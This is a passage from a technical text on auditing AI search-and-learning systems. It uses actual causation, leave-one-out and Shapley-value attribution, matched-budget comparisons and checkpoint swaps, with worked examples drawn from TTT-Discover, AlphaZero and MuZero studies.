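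Replacing either the prior or the evaluator alone does not change the choice, because the other is still enough to make A win. By the but-for test, neither component is a cause, which is absurd because A no longer wins outright when both are replaced. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It should be common in a well-trained system, whose prior and evaluator ought to agree on most easy choices.

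A different failure appears with preemption, where one component determines the outcome before another that would have produced the same outcome takes effect. In this example, C's value is lowered to 0.10, the other values are the original ones, and the auditor wants to know why C lost. With a uniform prior, the visits are 5, 13 and 2, so the search evaluates C but selects B because C's value is low. With the original prior and C's value raised to 0.80, the visits are 11, 9 and 0, because the search never reaches C. C therefore loses whichever component the auditor replaces. But the log shows zero visits to C, so the value of 0.10 was never used and cannot have influenced the search. The low prior excluded C, and the low value would have done so if the search had reached it.

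Many explanation tools share this problem. Counterfactual explanations tell a person what would have had to differ for a decision to change. According to *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), they miss both overdetermination and preemption because they use but-for reasoning.

### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed the main repair, a definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event rather than a general law such as "smoking causes cancer". *Causes and Explanations* (2013) sets out their original definition, and Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

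In Halpern's standard example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and her throw fails the but-for test. People still say that Suzy broke the bottle, because her rock hit it and Billy's did not. Halpern's rule captures this by letting us hold other facts fixed as they actually were when we test a cause. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. No fact we could hold fixed in this way makes the breakage depend on Billy's throw.

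In full, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ when three conditions hold. Both must have happened. There must be a set of other variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

which reads "if X were x′ and W stayed at w, the outcome would not occur". And no smaller part of X may be enough by itself. If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

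C's defeat has the same structure as the broken bottle. C loses if the search never tries it, or if the search tries it and it scores badly. In the actual run the search never tried C, so "tried and scored badly" is false. If that fact is held fixed and the prior is replaced with a uniform one, C no longer loses, so the prior is an actual cause. The poor value is not, because changing it makes no difference while the search never tries C, whichever facts are held fixed. To run this test on the real program, the auditor has to give the search a good score for C as well as the uniform prior. With a score of 0.80, C gets 13 of the 20 visits.

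The versions of the definition treat overdetermination differently. The original lets the auditor set other variables to values they did not have, so the auditor can test the prior in a run with flat values, where it does matter. This version counts the prior and the evaluator as two causes of A's victory. Halpern's later version forbids such settings and counts the two together as one joint cause, of which each is a part. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) describes two arsonists who each drop a match that would have been enough to start the fire, and calls each of them an actual cause. Under the later version, each would be part of a cause. The difference matters little for an audit report that prints the table of altered runs, because readers can use the table to apply either version.

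Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, turn the later definition into a number. Their system audits accidents involving several AI agents and robots. It first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, and then grades the rest with

ρ = 1 / (number of joint causes + number of facts held fixed).

For A's overdetermined victory, this formula gives the prior and the evaluator ½ each. For C's defeat, it gives the prior ½, because the test holds one fact fixed, and the evaluator 0. The grades in the second case add up to ½, and Du and Chen stress that they are not shares of a total. Anyone who needs shares has to use another method, such as Shapley values.

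Audita reports a cause only after a replay confirms it. For an exact replay, Du and Chen require fixed weights and a server that runs one request at a time. When these conditions can't be met, as with a hosted model, the system uses repeated runs and a confidence interval instead. Confirmation by rerunning the system is a sensible standard for any claim that one component caused a choice, because the causal model behind the claim may be wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

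### Difficulties with actual causes

The verdict depends on which variables the auditor puts in the causal model. C's low prior was the only cause because the model separated "never tried" from "tried and scored badly". Without that distinction, the low prior and the poor value become a joint cause, as if both had operated. Halpern accepts this dependence and shows that it also arises with Suzy and Billy, whose throws are interchangeable in a model without variables for whose rock hit. He also says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one. The dependence is less worrying for search systems that log visit counts, because the counts show whether C was tried and so justify the finer model. If the log omits them, the auditor has to guess whether it was tried.

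The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the auditor allows. In another of Halpern's cases, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. The earlier versions of the definition always count the larger polluter as a cause. They also count the smaller one if the larger could have dumped 50 kilograms instead, but not if the larger one's only options were 0 and 100. An auditor who allows only "original prior" and "uniform prior" restricts the alternatives in the same way, and might get a different verdict by allowing priors in between.

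Some causes that satisfy a formal definition seem implausible. Suppose a filter removes programs that would delete files, and the proposer never writes one. Under the earlier definitions, the filter can still count as a cause of the safe result, because it would have caught a dangerous program if the proposer had written one. Under Halpern's version, the filter alone is not a cause, but it forms a joint cause with the fact that the proposer wrote no such program. Halpern suggests discounting hypothetical situations that are less normal than what actually happened. This often matches intuition, but someone has to decide what is normal, and the operator and the auditor may disagree.

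Finally, Halpern proves that checking whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the model grows. An auditor can run all eight combinations of three components, but with 30 variables, each either fixed or free, there are about a billion sets to consider.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, propose sampling those sets of fixed facts instead of searching them all. Their example is a bank that rejects every woman and checks credit scores only for men. Alice has bad credit and the bank turns her down. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not have helped, so neither is a but-for cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender does change the decision, which identifies her gender as a cause.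 Halpern asks whether any set of fixed facts reveals a dependence, while Urbaniak and colleagues measure how much of a weighted collection of sets does, which gives a graded score. The score agreed with actual causation in all ten checks on a synthetic model they built.

Sampling may miss a rare but decisive set, or include it among so many uninformative sets that it is hard to notice. The method also needs a causal model that can simulate the alternatives. For a search rule, the program itself can serve as that model, which makes sampling more attractive here than in medicine or lending, where the model is always an estimate.

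### Components outside the conditions of their training

Every test so far assumes that the untouched components keep working normally, but they may not. A learned evaluator trains on positions that the search reached using the original prior. With a uniform prior, the search reaches different positions, where the evaluator may be less accurate.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured the effect. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the video game Breakout. They replaced the prior with a uniform one during planning. They also replaced the value network with random playouts inside MuZero's learned model of the game, to isolate that model. Planning with a uniform prior worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

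The prior both guided the search and kept it in the region where the learned model was accurate. The but-for test attributes both effects to the prior, so its result can overstate how much the prior's guidance contributed. As a control, He and colleagues ran the same search with the game's true rules in place of the learned model. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt the search much less when it had the true rules. In Cart Pole, they also measured the learned model's prediction errors and found larger ones along the paths that the search explored under a uniform prior.

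AlphaZero has the real rules, so it avoids errors of that kind, but its value estimates have a similar weakness. Trudeau and Bowling note that the accuracy of these estimates depends on which positions the network saw in training. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaZero's value estimates for every legal position in noughts and crosses with the true results. The program played perfectly, but its value estimates were far off in positions it had rarely or never visited, and in some positions its prior picked the winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss. In Connect Four, they made the program play its least likely moves and collected over 50,000 endgame positions with badly wrong values. A uniform prior also pushes a search towards moves that the trained prior considers unlikely.

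In the worked example, the program plays C with a uniform prior because the evaluator gives C a value of 0.80. That value may be wrong if the evaluator learned from games in which the program almost never played C. The switch to C therefore doesn't show that the original prior made the program miss a better action. To establish that, the auditor has to check C independently, for example by playing it out against a strong opponent.

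An evaluator that runs a test suite is not a trained model, so its scores remain reliable whatever programs the search produces. The language model that proposes programs can still be affected by a change to the search. If an altered search rule gives it parent programs unlike any it saw during the original run, its output may be weaker because the prompts are unfamiliar rather than because the original rule was better.

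A smaller change to the prior reduces the risk. A prior halfway between the original and the uniform one gives A, B and C weights of about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. After 20 simulations, they have 6, 7 and 7 visits. A is still not chosen, so the finding that A depended on the prior does not rest on the uniform case alone. The finding that C would have replaced A is less certain, because B and C tie and the tie-breaking rule selects B.

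## Dividing the credit for a result between search, model and learning

A search run involves hundreds of choices but ends with one result, and most questions about credit concern that result. For example, an operator deciding whether to pay for reinforcement learning wants to know how much of a speed-up the search would have achieved without it. The usual way to find out is ablation, which means repeating the whole run with a component removed.

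Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran ablations on the GPU task TriMul. Four of their runs cover every combination of search and learning, each with a budget of 25,600 attempts. In runs without search, every attempt starts from the same initial program instead of an earlier solution, and in runs without learning, the model's weights stay fixed.

| Best runtime in microseconds | No learning | Learning |
|---|---|---|
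| No search | 5,352.36 | 5,274.03 |
| PUCT search | 2,060.70 | 1,203.10 |

A full factorial design tests every combination of components. It needs 2ⁿ runs for n components, so two components take four runs and five take 32. At around $500 a run, testing five components would cost about $16,000, not counting repeat runs to check whether results were due to chance.

### Leave-one-out scores

A method that takes less computation starts from the full system and removes one component at a time. Removing search raises the best runtime by 4,071 microseconds, and removing learning raises it by 858. These leave-one-out scores add up to 4,929 microseconds, about 780 more than the whole improvement of 4,149 (from 5,352 to 1,203).

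The excess arises because each component saves more time when the other is present. Learning saves 858 microseconds with search and only 78 without it. The difference of 779 is the interaction, the part of the gain that needs both components, and leave-one-out scores count it twice. Adding each component alone to the bare system omits the interaction, so search gets 3,292 microseconds and learning 78, which together fall 779 short of the total.

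A plausible reason for the interaction is that, without search, the model starts from the same slow program every time, so its updates train it on thousands of mediocre programs. With search, it can practise improving programs that are already good.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the whole improvement among the components. Each component's value is what it adds when it joins the system, averaged over every possible order of adding the components. These orders are hypothetical and unrelated to the order in which the components act during a run.

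| Order of joining | Gain from search | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then learning | 3,291.7 | 857.6 |
| Learning, then search | 4,070.9 | 78.3 |
| Average | 3,681.3 | 468.0 |
| Share of the total | 88.7% | 11.3% |

For any number of components n, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of components that leaves out component i, and v(S) is the result with only the components in S switched on. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the components in S join before i. With two components it is always ½.

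The averages depend on how one measures improvement. Measured in microseconds, a drop from 5,000 to 4,000 counts ten times as much as a drop from 1,300 to 1,200. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios count equally. Search alone makes the program 2.60 times as fast, learning alone 1.01 times, and both together 4.45 times. A third option is TTT-Discover's training reward, which is proportional to one divided by the runtime.

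| Measure | Search | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Microseconds saved | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Logarithm of the runtime | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Reward | 72.9% | 27.1% |

Learning's share more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, although the four runtimes are the same. A company that pays for processor time per call has reason to use microseconds, while logarithms are better for comparing tasks with very different runtimes. The analyst should pick the scale before calculating the shares, because otherwise anyone who wants to promote or dismiss learning could pick the row that best supports their view.

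### Changing the alternative

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried a less drastic alternative than no search, called ε-greedy reuse, which usually builds on the best solution so far and picks another at random one time in ten. With learning on, it reached 1,328.89 microseconds. PUCT improved on that by only 126 microseconds, about 3 per cent of its improvement over no search. Almost all of the credit that the first table gives to search therefore belongs to reusing earlier solutions, and very little to the formula for selecting them.

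The value of learning varies as widely with its training objective. All the runs in the next table used PUCT.

| Training objective | Best runtime | Saving compared with no learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,060.70 | – |
| Average reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,985.67 | 75 |
| Extra weight on the best attempts, with a constant β | 1,483.83 | 577 |
| The same, with β adapted to each starting point | 1,203.10 | 858 |

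If ordinary reinforcement learning replaces TTT-Discover's own objective in the four-run calculation, learning's Shapley share, measured in microseconds, falls from 11.3 to 1.5 per cent. A claim that "learning contributed 11 per cent" is therefore incomplete unless it names the objective.

Each of these runtimes comes from the best program in a single run of 25,600 attempts, so it can depend heavily on one lucky attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues link the good result of ε-greedy reuse to a lucky program early in the run. If the best runtimes from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 100 microseconds, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 141 microseconds. The 126-microsecond difference between PUCT and ε-greedy reuse could then easily be chance, while the 858-microsecond difference for learning could not. Reducing the standard error to 50 microseconds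 would take eight runs of each version, at a total cost of about $8,000.

Another reason for caution is that ablations usually favour the full system, because that is the version its developers have spent their time tuning. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fixed the learning rate, batch size and LoRA rank early in the project, and they accept that further tuning might improve the reduced versions.

### The model's share

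These calculations give the model no credit, because gpt-oss-120b wrote the programs in all the runs. The percentages divide only the improvement over 5,352 microseconds, the time the model reached when it was sampled repeatedly and the evaluator picked the best attempt.

The model can be included as a third component by assuming that a run without it earns a reward of 0, which ignores the slow program that the run starts with. On the reward scale, the model then gets 54 per cent of the credit, search 32 per cent and learning 14 per cent. These figures are a poor measure of this particular model's quality, since any proposer the system cannot run without would get a large share.

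Comparing two models is more informative. On the mathematical problems, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran the full system with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

| Bound reached (lower is better) | Erdős problem | First autocorrelation inequality |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, full system | 0.380876 | 1.50287 |
| Qwen3-8B, full system | 0.380932 | 1.50525 |
| gpt-oss-120b, repeated sampling only | 0.380906 | 1.51004 |

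On the Erdős problem, changing the model worsens the result by 0.000056, and removing search and learning together worsens it by 0.000030. On the inequality, the corresponding losses are 0.00238 and 0.00717. Whether the model matters more than search and learning combined therefore depends on the problem, even within the same area of mathematics. These are leave-one-out scores. A Shapley division would need a fourth run for each problem, using Qwen3-8B with repeated sampling only.

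### Comparisons with a matched budget

An ablation compares a system with a reduced version of itself. An operator may also want to know whether a simpler method would have done as well for the same money. The answer depends on how one measures the budget. The TTT-Discover ablations match the number of attempts, but the runs with learning also used compute for 50 updates.

#### Counting tokens

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how much the unit matters. They tested three evolutionary search methods, which keep an archive of programs and ask a frozen model to improve them, on five tasks. They ran each method 40 times on each task, with 200 iterations per run, for 600 runs in all. For comparison, they sampled 8,000 independent programs per task from the same model, gpt-5-mini, giving it only the task description.

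Each evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because its prompt contained the current program and part of the archive. An independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000. When both methods make the same number of proposals, evolution therefore uses nearly six times as much compute on average. When both used the same number of tokens, evolution won by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 pairings, lost slightly in one, and won by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three.

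All three large wins were on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle formed by any three of them as large as possible. According to Oved and colleagues, editing a good solution to this problem keeps producing improvements for a long time, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good as an edit. TriMul seems to be like the Heilbronn problem in this way, since TTT-Discover did so badly on it without reuse.

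The paper's results only partly support the claim in its abstract that evolution's margin is "often an accounting artifact". When evolution and sampling were compared at equal numbers of proposals, evolution's margin was already 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 pairings. Comparing them at equal numbers of tokens instead lowered the average ratio of evolution's score to that of sampling from 1.09 to 1.07.

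Checking the programs led to a much larger correction. On one task, evolution appeared to score 5.06 times as high as sampling, but the evaluator had accepted a best program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. When the researchers excluded such programs, the ratio fell to 1.02. Without that check, an attribution study would have credited search with a gain that came from a fault in the evaluator.

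The comparison also favours sampling because Oved and colleagues stopped it at the budget their pool of independent samples could cover, about a fifth of the evolutionary data. Evolution was still improving at that point and sampling had levelled off on most tasks, so longer runs would probably show larger margins for evolution.

#### Removing the selection rule

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simple methods. The first samples programs independently and keeps the best. In the second, sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes programs in batches. The prompt for each new batch includes a random selection of programs from the previous batch that ran without errors, so the method reuses earlier programs without favouring higher-scoring ones.

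With a budget of $20 per method per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. On the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling scored lowest of the three, with 0.0334 against 0.0356 for ShinkaEvolve and 0.0365 for sequential sampling. This fits the results of Oved and colleagues and suggests that reuse matters on this problem, while careful selection may not.

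ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a few of these results could change if someone repeated them. The simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve divided its calls between that model and two cheaper ones from the same family, so part of the difference in results may come from the language models rather than the search methods.

Gideoni and colleagues found larger effects outside the search. For one problem, an uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had. Dividing credit among the system's components misses this human contribution, because every run being compared uses the same formulation.

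Prompts can also contain human knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes expert hints. ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result in all three runs with those hints, and in one of three with a plain prompt. Six runs are too few to measure the effect, but the difference is a good reason to give every method the same prompt.

Gideoni and colleagues also compared methods on agent scaffolds, which are programs that combine several model calls to answer a question. The search methods selected scaffolds using only three evaluations of each, and the selected scaffolds' accuracy dropped by more than 10 per cent on new questions. Gideoni and colleagues evaluated each selected scaffold ten times and estimated a 0.49 probability that ShinkaEvolve's would beat the one from independent sampling. The apparent differences between the methods had come mostly from noise in the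 evaluator.

#### Holding the infrastructure fixed

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Such agents often come with their own code editors, which makes it hard to tell whether a good result is due to the search or the editor. The researchers gave all six the same editor, the same model (GPT-5.4) and 100 experiments per run, and ran each agent three times on each task.

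| Agent | Search method | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search with a written journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if it helps | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Improves the best solution or repairs failed ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving population | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of ideas | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

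Improvements are scaled so that 1 equals the full range between the worst and best possible values of a task's measure. The simplest method nearly tied with the most elaborate one. But the averages depend heavily on a few tasks. One privacy task accounts for 0.025 of The AI Scientist v2's 0.042 lead over OpenEvolve.

Zou and colleagues propose that greedy search works best on tasks where small changes often help, and broader search on tasks where they rarely do. They built an agent that starts greedily and branches out when progress stalls. It averaged 0.208. They designed it after seeing the results on these 18 tasks and tested it on the same tasks, so the idea still needs testing on new ones.

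FML-bench also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the search rule. Each agent kept its own prompts and memory, so the scores reflect its whole strategy. The budget limited experiments rather than tokens, and average token use ranged from 0.93 million to 2.29 million per run. Across all 324 runs, however, token use had practically no correlation with improvement.

Comparisons with published scores control for even less. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports medals on 70.22 per cent of the 75 machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench, 4.92 percentage points above the best earlier result. This is a difference between two complete systems, so it cannot be credited to any one component without further experiments.

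Across these studies, the choice of search method often matters less than the task, the evaluator and the formulation of the problem. Consistent with this, Pelleriti and colleagues found that tuning one mid-run program matched the final best in 13 of 15 cases. None of the three comparisons includes a model that learns during the run, so they don't measure how much learning contributes.

### When more search makes the result worse

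The credit for search can also change with the size of the search. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaZero-style tree search with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. At each step, the search used PUCT and a learned value model to choose the next sentence of a solution. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Game24, a game of making 24 from four numbers.

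| Accuracy | Small budget | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero-style search | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game24, AlphaZero-style search | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game24, ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, sampling 32 answers and keeping the one with the highest value estimate scored 53.4 per cent. AlphaZero-style search scored 3.3 percentage points higher at the medium budget and 0.2 higher at the large one, which used more than twice as many tokens. The fall on Game24 is 1.4 points, little more than the spread of about 1 point between different settings, so the evidence for a decline is stronger on GSM8K.

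Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees behind wrong answers and found that the search kept returning to a few options while it neglected others. The imbalance grew with the search budget. Because the final choice favours the most visited option, the system passed over better alternatives.

The remedy, ReSCALE, changes how the search divides its budget at the first step but leaves the model and its training unchanged. It samples candidates without repeats by adding random Gumbel noise to the logarithms of the model's probabilities. Sequential Halving then splits the budget into equal rounds and drops the weaker half of the candidates after each one, so no candidate can take most of the budget early on. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, the first round gives each candidate one simulation, the second gives the best four two each, and the third gives the last two four each.

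In an ablation on GSM8K, ReSCALE reached 60.1 per cent accuracy, which fell by 4.7 per cent without Sequential Halving and by 1.7 per cent without the noise. The ablation again removed only one component at a time, so it cannot show how much the two depend on each other. It also did not separately test ReSCALE's change to how the search selects moves deeper in the tree.

Auditors therefore need to state the budget at which the contribution of search was measured. An operator who measured it at the large budget might have concluded that tree search was useless for this model, when the problem was how the selection rule used the extra simulations.

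### For and against Shapley values

The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only way of dividing credit that meets four reasonable conditions, listed in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026). The shares add up to the whole, components that play the same role get equal shares, a component that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares for two results add up to the shares for their sum. Shapley values also avoid deciding which component "came first", a choice that would move 779 microseconds between search and learning in the TriMul example.

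*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a working system. Four models of different sizes each propose a plan for a task, all four judge the plans, and the model whose plan best balances estimated cost and value does the work. On the hardest coding tasks, the largest model received 65.8 per cent of the credit and the smallest received none. When the smaller models could learn from the outcomes of earlier auctions, the largest model's share fell to 30.4 per cent and the smallest's rose to 9.3 per cent.

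Without that memory, the largest model received the most credit on every group of tasks, even where the system did not select it most often. Alazraki and colleagues attribute this to its work as a judge. Counting selections would have left that work out, which is a good reason to use Shapley values. But the calculation removes a model from all its roles at once, so it cannot show how much of the 65.8 per cent came from judging. Separating the two roles would turn four components into eight and raise the number of combinations from 16 to 256.

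Splitting a component can also change the other components' shares of the credit. The TriMul data allow a direct test if learning is split into updating the weights at all and using TTT-Discover's special objective instead of the average reward. The objective has no effect without updates, so a run without updates counts for either objective, and the published runs cover all eight combinations.

| Share of the microseconds saved | Two components | Three components |
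|---|---|---|
| Search | 88.7% | 85.8% |
| Updating the weights | 11.3% (with the objective) | 7.7% |
| Special objective | (included above) | 6.5% |

Credit of 2.9 percentage points moves from search to learning, although the search and the full system are unchanged. Whoever draws up the list of components can therefore shift credit without changing any measurement. An auditor should fix the list in advance and recalculate with another reasonable list to see whether the conclusion holds.

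Another objection is that dividing joint gains equally is a convention. The gain of 779 microseconds exists only when search and learning are both present, and no experiment can show that half of it belongs to each. The calculation also gives full weight to systems that nobody would build, such as learning without search, which determines half of each component's score. For deciding whether to drop learning from the existing system, the leave-one-out figure of 858 microseconds is more useful than the Shapley value of 468.

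Jiang and colleagues raise two more difficulties. A list of components does not show when each one acts or what receives its output, and these details can change the result. For example, a system that learns only in the first half of a run and one that learns only in the second half both contain "search and learning". Reruns also take a lot of compute, and they are unstable because removing one component changes the prompts and outputs that follow.

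Their alternative uses a single recorded run. A language model traces which pieces of text support the final answer and finds the smallest group of agents whose work was sufficient to produce it. In one example, agent B supplies a piece of evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E answers directly from B's version, so B and E each get half the credit and C gets none. On a medical task with three agents, the method needed 85.7 per cent fewer model calls than a full Shapley calculation, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.814 (Kendall's τ) with those from the full calculation.

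This approach suits teams of agents that pass text to one another. It would work less well on TTT-Discover, where the search rule and the learning update produce no text. A language model also can't trace the failed attempts that trained the weights to any passage in the final program.

### Why average credit does not explain one decision

Shapley values can also divide the credit for a single choice, but they use only the outcomes of the altered runs. This matters in two of the made-up cases with actions A, B and C, the one where A's win was overdetermined and the one where C lost without the search ever trying it.

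| Components left as they were | First case: A wins | Second case: C loses |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and evaluator | yes | yes |
| Prior only | yes | yes |
| Evaluator only | yes | yes |
| Neither | no | no |

The columns are identical, so the Shapley value gives the prior and the evaluator half the credit each in both cases. This is sensible in the first case, and better than leave-one-out, which gives both a score of zero. In the second case, it gives half the credit to the evaluator's low value for C, which the search never used. C's visit count of zero distinguishes this case from the first, but the Shapley formula doesn't include visit counts.

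Averages over many runs obscure more, because a component's contribution can vary from run to run. Suppose that learning accounts for 20 per cent of the average improvement across 100 runs of the sorting system. In one of those runs, the winning version came from the first batch, before the first update, so learning contributed nothing to it, as the trace shows. An average can also be zero when a component affects the result of every run, for instance if the updates make the result 100 microseconds faster in half the runs and 100 microseconds slower in the other half.

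In FML-bench, the average scores of The AI Scientist v2, which uses tree search, and Autoresearch, which uses greedy search, differ by only 0.001. But on a task about learning image representations (Solo-learn), the tree search scored 0.113 and the greedy search 0.003. On a task about private training (Opacus), the tree search scored 0.000 and the greedy search 0.054. It would be wrong on both tasks to argue from the averages that the search method made no difference to the result.

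The same limit applies to the 11.3 per cent for learning on TriMul. The run without learning built up a different archive of programs from the start, so it contains no counterpart to the attempt that produced the winning program. To find out whether the updates mattered for that attempt, an auditor has to reuse its prompt and starting solution and draw many samples from both the original and the trained weights, changing nothing else. The samples would show how much the updates changed the chance of writing a program that fast.

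## Tracing what the learning updates changed

Training copies the results of the search into the model, which makes it harder to compare the model before and after training. AlphaZero trains its network to match the search's visit counts, so the network's prior in the next search already reflects the outcome of the last one.

The made-up choice between actions A, B and C shows how quickly this blurs attribution. The evaluator's values are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80, and each search runs 20 simulations. Suppose that after each search the network learns each action's share of the visits exactly.

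| Round | Prior for A, B, C | Visits to A, B, C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 11, 9, 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 8, 12, 0 | B |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 5, 15, 0 | B |

By round 3, the program would play B even without searching, because two earlier searches had found that the evaluator scored B higher. The original prior favoured A by almost three to one. An auditor who tested only round 3 would conclude that search made no difference. If the auditor puts the original prior back into round 3, the program plays A again.

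The loop also preserves omissions. The first search never tried C, the action with the highest value, so training cut C's prior from 0.05 to 0 and no later search can reach it. AlphaZero makes such omissions less likely by adding random noise during self-play.

*StarOR* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar loop within a single problem. It turns a word problem into an optimisation program in four stages. At each stage the model writes several candidates, which both extend the search tree and serve as the training batch. The system calculates P from the candidates' probabilities under the updated weights, so an update can change which candidates the search favours as well as which ones it receives. A logged P is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the weights produced it.

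StarOR has no correct answers to check against, so part of a candidate's reward depends on how many other candidates reach the same result. The reward also depends on whether the program runs and gives plausible results on test cases, but agreement counts for more as the search goes on. If most candidates share a mistake, the update can make it more common, and the next batch will then agree even more. An auditor should therefore not treat growing agreement in such a system as independent confirmation.

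### Swapping checkpoints

To isolate the effect of an update, an auditor can run the same step with the weights from before and after it:

1. Define the event before drawing any samples, for example "writes a correct radix sort".
2. Restore the recorded prompt, parent solution, search statistics, sampling settings and evaluator.
3. Confirm that the checkpoint used in the run gives the logged token probabilities, within the model's normal discrepancy.
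4. If the model's probabilities serve as P, keep the list of candidates fixed, calculate P under each checkpoint and run the search rule with both sets.
5. If the model writes the candidates, draw new attempts from each checkpoint and count how often the event occurs.

The auditor can also measure how much each update changed the probability of one recorded text. The total change in the text's log probability over 39 updates is the sum of the changes at each update. Running a 16,000-token attempt through all 40 checkpoints means processing 640,000 tokens, less than 0.2 per cent of what a TTT-Discover run generates. The auditor can then identify the updates that made that exact text more likely, but these may not be the updates that made its method more likely.

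#### A made-up radix sort

Suppose an update raises the chance that one attempt contains a correct radix sort from 0.0001 to 0.005. In a batch of 512 independent attempts, the chance of at least one is

old weights: 1 − 0.9999⁵¹² = 5.0%

new weights: 1 − 0.995⁵¹² = 92.3%

Of 1,000 such batches, about 923 would include a radix sort under the new weights, compared with about 50 under the old weights. The difference of 873 is 95 per cent of the 923.

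Reading that figure as the probability that the update caused a particular appearance requires pairing each new-weights batch with a hypothetical old-weights batch that uses the same random numbers. Both batches can contain a radix sort in at most 5.0 per cent of pairs, because the old weights succeed no more often than that. The update therefore caused at least 95 per cent of the new weights' successes. The share is exactly 95 per cent if the update never prevented a radix sort that the old weights would have written, and higher if it sometimes did.

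The calculation also requires that only the weights differ. Comparing batch 1 with batch 40 in the log would not work, because the prompts changed too. The success rate under the new weights has to come from fresh samples, since the recorded batch may have attracted attention only because it happened to score well.

A swap also measures only an update's direct effect, because it holds fixed the parent solution in the prompt, which earlier updates may have helped produce. Even if old and new weights do equally well from that parent, learning may still have been necessary to reach it.

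The test is expensive when successes are rare. At 2 cents an attempt, 2,000 attempts with the old weights cost about $40. If none succeeds, the old rate could be as high as 0.15 per cent, and the auditor can claim only that at least 42 per cent of the successes were due to the update (taking the new rate as known). If none of 10,000 attempts succeeds, the auditor can claim at least 85 per cent, but the test costs about $200. Running 30,000 attempts, enough to expect three successes at the true old rate, would cost more than the original run.

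### From an update to the attempts behind it

A swap shows how much an update mattered but not which of its 512 attempts were responsible. The usual way to estimate this is to compare gradients. A text's gradient is the direction of weight change that raises the text's probability fastest.

In a toy model with two weights, suppose the radix-sort text has gradient (2, 1) and three training attempts have gradients (3, 0), (−1, 4) and (−2, 1). Multiplying each attempt's gradient by the text's gradient, entry by entry, and adding the results gives 6, 2 and −3. If the update moves the weights by 0.01 times each attempt's gradient, the three attempts change the text's log probability by about +0.06, +0.02 and −0.03. TracIn, a standard method, adds up such products over a series of checkpoints.

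Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, applied this kind of estimate to online reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data. They studied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, and traced each checkpoint to the records in the most recent training buffer. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies a similar score to language models and trains only on attempts with positive estimated influence. It measures improvement against a set of preferred answers, so the scores show which attempts moved the model towards those answers. A different set could change how the attempts rank.

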